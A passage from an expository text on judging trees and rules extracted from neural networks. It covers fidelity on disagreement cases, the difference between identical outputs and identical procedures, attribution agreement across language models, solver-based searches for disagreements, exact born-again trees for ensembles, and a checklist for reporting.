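One reply to Eshbaugh is that the surrogate in the insurance example succeeded, because it was meant to learn the network's function, not the true costs. An auditor who wants to know why a bank's network rejects applicants needs a description that includes the network's mistakes. A tree that corrected those mistakes would be more accurate, but it would hide what the auditor is looking for.

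This reply is right about audits, and one test that follows from it is to measure fidelity on the inputs that the network gets wrong. *AtomEx* did this for pictures that the classifiers had wrongly accepted. The scorecards also accepted 98% of one set and 91% of another, reproducing most of the errors, but the sets held only 21 and 7 pictures.

The reply does not help someone who wants to replace the network, learn about the world from it, or find out what it has learned that simpler models miss. A good test for the last purpose is to measure fidelity only on inputs where the network and a simple model trained on the data disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,000 inputs, and the extracted tree matches the network on 15 of those. The other 45 lower the tree's overall fidelity by only 4.5 percentage points, but they are three quarters of the inputs where the network differs from the simple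 model.

### The same answers by different procedures

Even perfect fidelity does not show that the network computes its answers by the extracted rules. The six-node loan tree matches the loan network for all 32 applicants, but the network adds up weights and compares the total with zero instead of running a sequence of tests.

Two trees can also differ in procedure. McTavish and colleagues point out that a tree for "x₁ and x₂" that tests x₁ first cannot proceed if x₁ is missing, while one that tests x₂ first can still return "no" whenever x₂ is false. A common importance measure, the total impurity each feature removes, also ranks the two features differently in the two trees. The test order and importance scores therefore belong to the particular tree, and a reader should not attribute them to the network.

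In practice, the models may also differ on inputs nobody has tried. Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, study auditors who must reconstruct a classifier from a fixed set of its answers and cannot ask for more. They argue that an auditor can judge a reconstruction only by how closely its behaviour matches the original's, because many classifiers with different decision boundaries fit such a set equally well. More queries can reveal differences in output, but no number of them can distinguish two procedures that give the same output for every input.

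Evidence about a network's procedure has to come from inside the network. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined three large networks that predict from a labelled table. Their accuracies over 49 data sets were almost equal, between 85.4% and 86.4%. In one of them, TabPFNv2, the prediction closely follows a weighted vote among the labelled rows the network attends to most. In another, TabICLv2, the prediction follows a different rule, which averages the internal representations of each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest.

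They tested the voting rule by making TabPFNv2 attend to all rows equally at the layer where the vote takes place, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. Applying the class-average rule to TabPFNv2's internal representations gave an accuracy 33 points below the network's own. These networks had similar accuracy, not identical answers, so the study does not compare procedures with exactly the same function. But it shows what a claim about mechanism requires. Biloš and colleagues accept a rule as faithful only if it meets four conditions:

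- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the network's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
- Its classes agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8.
- It still holds after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule.

A pedagogical method can check the first three conditions, but the last requires access to the network's internals. The rules for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 met all four conditions on 40 and 43 of the 49 data sets, respectively. Even so, Biloš and colleagues present the rules as descriptions of behaviour that yield testable predictions, not as claims about the internal computation.

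### Agreement about which inputs matter

Checking whether the network and the extracted model depend on the same parts of an input is a finer test than comparing their answers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two versions of this test. One calculates feature-importance scores for both models and counts how many of the top features they share. The other compares the changes to an input that would alter each model's answer.

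In the loan example, the network and the two-node tree both predict repayment for an applicant with a steady income, a home, a repaid loan and no debts. Without the home, the network's total falls from 5 to 1, so it still predicts repayment, while the tree switches to default. Such a test shows that the home was necessary for the tree's prediction but not for the network's, which comparing their predictions for the original applicant would not reveal.

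Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how often this happens with language models. They wanted to know whether researchers can study an open model and apply the findings to a closed one, whose internals they cannot see. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they recorded the log-odds of the answer, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. This change is the sentence's attribution. For five open models they also compared internal measurements:

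| Quantity compared between two models | Median agreement (r²) |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Attributions, removing sentences | 0.451 |
| Attributions, removing single words | 0.168 |
| Attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a removal | 0.843 |
| How far that change points towards one answer | 0.201 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences, and one model's average attention to each sentence accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models can agree in their predictions or internal measurements without agreeing in their attributions. Noise does not explain the differences in attributions, since repeated measurements of them agreed with an r² of at least 0.913.

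It is less certain that the models' predictions agree more closely than their attributions. Much of the 0.718 comes from the models agreeing on which questions have the answer "yes". Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the median correlations were 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among those that both models also answered correctly, they were 0.214 and 0.559. This last group includes only cases where both models answered "yes", which narrows the range of log-odds and tends to lower their correlation.

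Agreement can also differ widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which its predictions were reliable.

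None of these models had been trained to imitate another, so the figures do not predict how an extracted tree would do. But the same test is easy to run on a tree, by changing one feature at a time in each held-out input and counting how often the tree and the network respond alike. The changed inputs should still be plausible.

Attribution tests still measure behaviour, not mechanism. McTavish and colleagues note that scores such as Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so two trees that always give the same answers get the same scores, even if they test the features in different orders.

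### Searching for disagreements

A tester can also look for inputs on which the models differ. One such input proves that they are not equivalent, but a failed search does not rule out disagreements. If 10,000 random inputs produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from that distribution. A bank that makes a million decisions a year could still see up to about 300 disagreements.

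A directed search, for example among inputs close to the tree's thresholds, usually finds disagreements between the tree and the network sooner than random sampling. These disagreements are useful as examples and as new training data for the learner. But the share of disagreements found this way is not an estimate of fidelity, because the search is aimed at inputs where disagreement is likely.

For small models, a solver can replace the search. It either finds an input that meets given conditions or proves that none exists. Somani used one to check two short programs meant to describe parts of a language model. Both programs matched every example in the data set. The solver found a three-symbol string on which the program for choosing closing quotation marks was wrong. It also proved that no such input exists for the program that chooses closing brackets, among the inputs the test allowed.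 The solver compared each program with a small network fitted to the original part, so the proof also depends on how well that network matches the original.

Any proof of this kind covers only a stated set of inputs. In another experiment, Somani altered a language model so that a solver could check part of it, and proved that part correct on 1,280 listed prompts. The solver found an input outside the list on which that part failed.

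### Exact equivalence for tree ensembles

For forests and boosted trees, an extracted tree can be proven to give the same answer as the ensemble for every possible input. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, find the smallest such tree. They took the name "born-again" from Breiman and Shang's method, which imitates the ensemble only on a sample.

The proof is possible because an ensemble's answer can change only at a threshold in one of its trees. The thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and the answer is constant within each. The algorithm then works out the smallest depth Φ needed for any region R made of neighbouring boxes:

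- Φ(R) = 0 if every box in R has the same class.
- Otherwise Φ(R) is the minimum, over all ways of cutting R in two at a threshold, of 1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part)).

With eight features and nine thresholds each, there are 100 million boxes and about 84 trillion regions. The algorithm can skip most of them, partly because a region needs a tree at least as deep as any region inside it does. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

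They tested the method on forests of ten small trees. The last column shows the result of removing every split that has training rows on only one side:

| Data set | Leaves in the whole forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Least-depth tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Rearrests | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
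| Average of six data sets | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 |

Most leaves in the exact trees describe regions with no training data. Pruning makes the trees readable, but they are no longer guaranteed to match the forest. Average accuracy barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but a pruned tree and its forest could be equally accurate and still give different answers.

A faster version of the algorithm samples 1,000 boxes at each node and chooses the split with the highest information gain. If all 1,000 boxes have the same class, a solver either proves that the whole region has that class or finds an exception. If it finds an exception, the tree keeps growing, whereas TREPAN would stop at that node based on the sample alone. The resulting trees are still exact, but they have about 20% more leaves on average than the smallest possible trees.

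Neural networks have no such grid of thresholds, and Vidal and colleagues consider exact equivalence typically unachievable for them. As the slanted boundary showed, some networks have no exact tree of single-feature tests, and the trees that Monke and colleagues build are exact but hard to read. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry suggest requiring exact agreement only in plausible regions, such as those that contain data. This would remove many of the leaves that pruning removes but still guarantee agreement in those regions.

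### What to report

Anyone who publishes an extracted model should state:

- which network and which of its outputs the model describes
- where the inputs for fitting and for testing came from, and how many there were
- the fidelity on held-out real inputs, with a confidence interval and the score of a constant answer
- the fidelity for each class and each leaf, with the number of test inputs behind each figure
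- the accuracy of the extracted model, the network and a model of similar size trained on the true labels
- the number of nodes and conditions, and how much the model changes between runs
- how the search for disagreements worked, with examples of any it found, or the domain of any proof
- the evidence for any claim about how the network works inside
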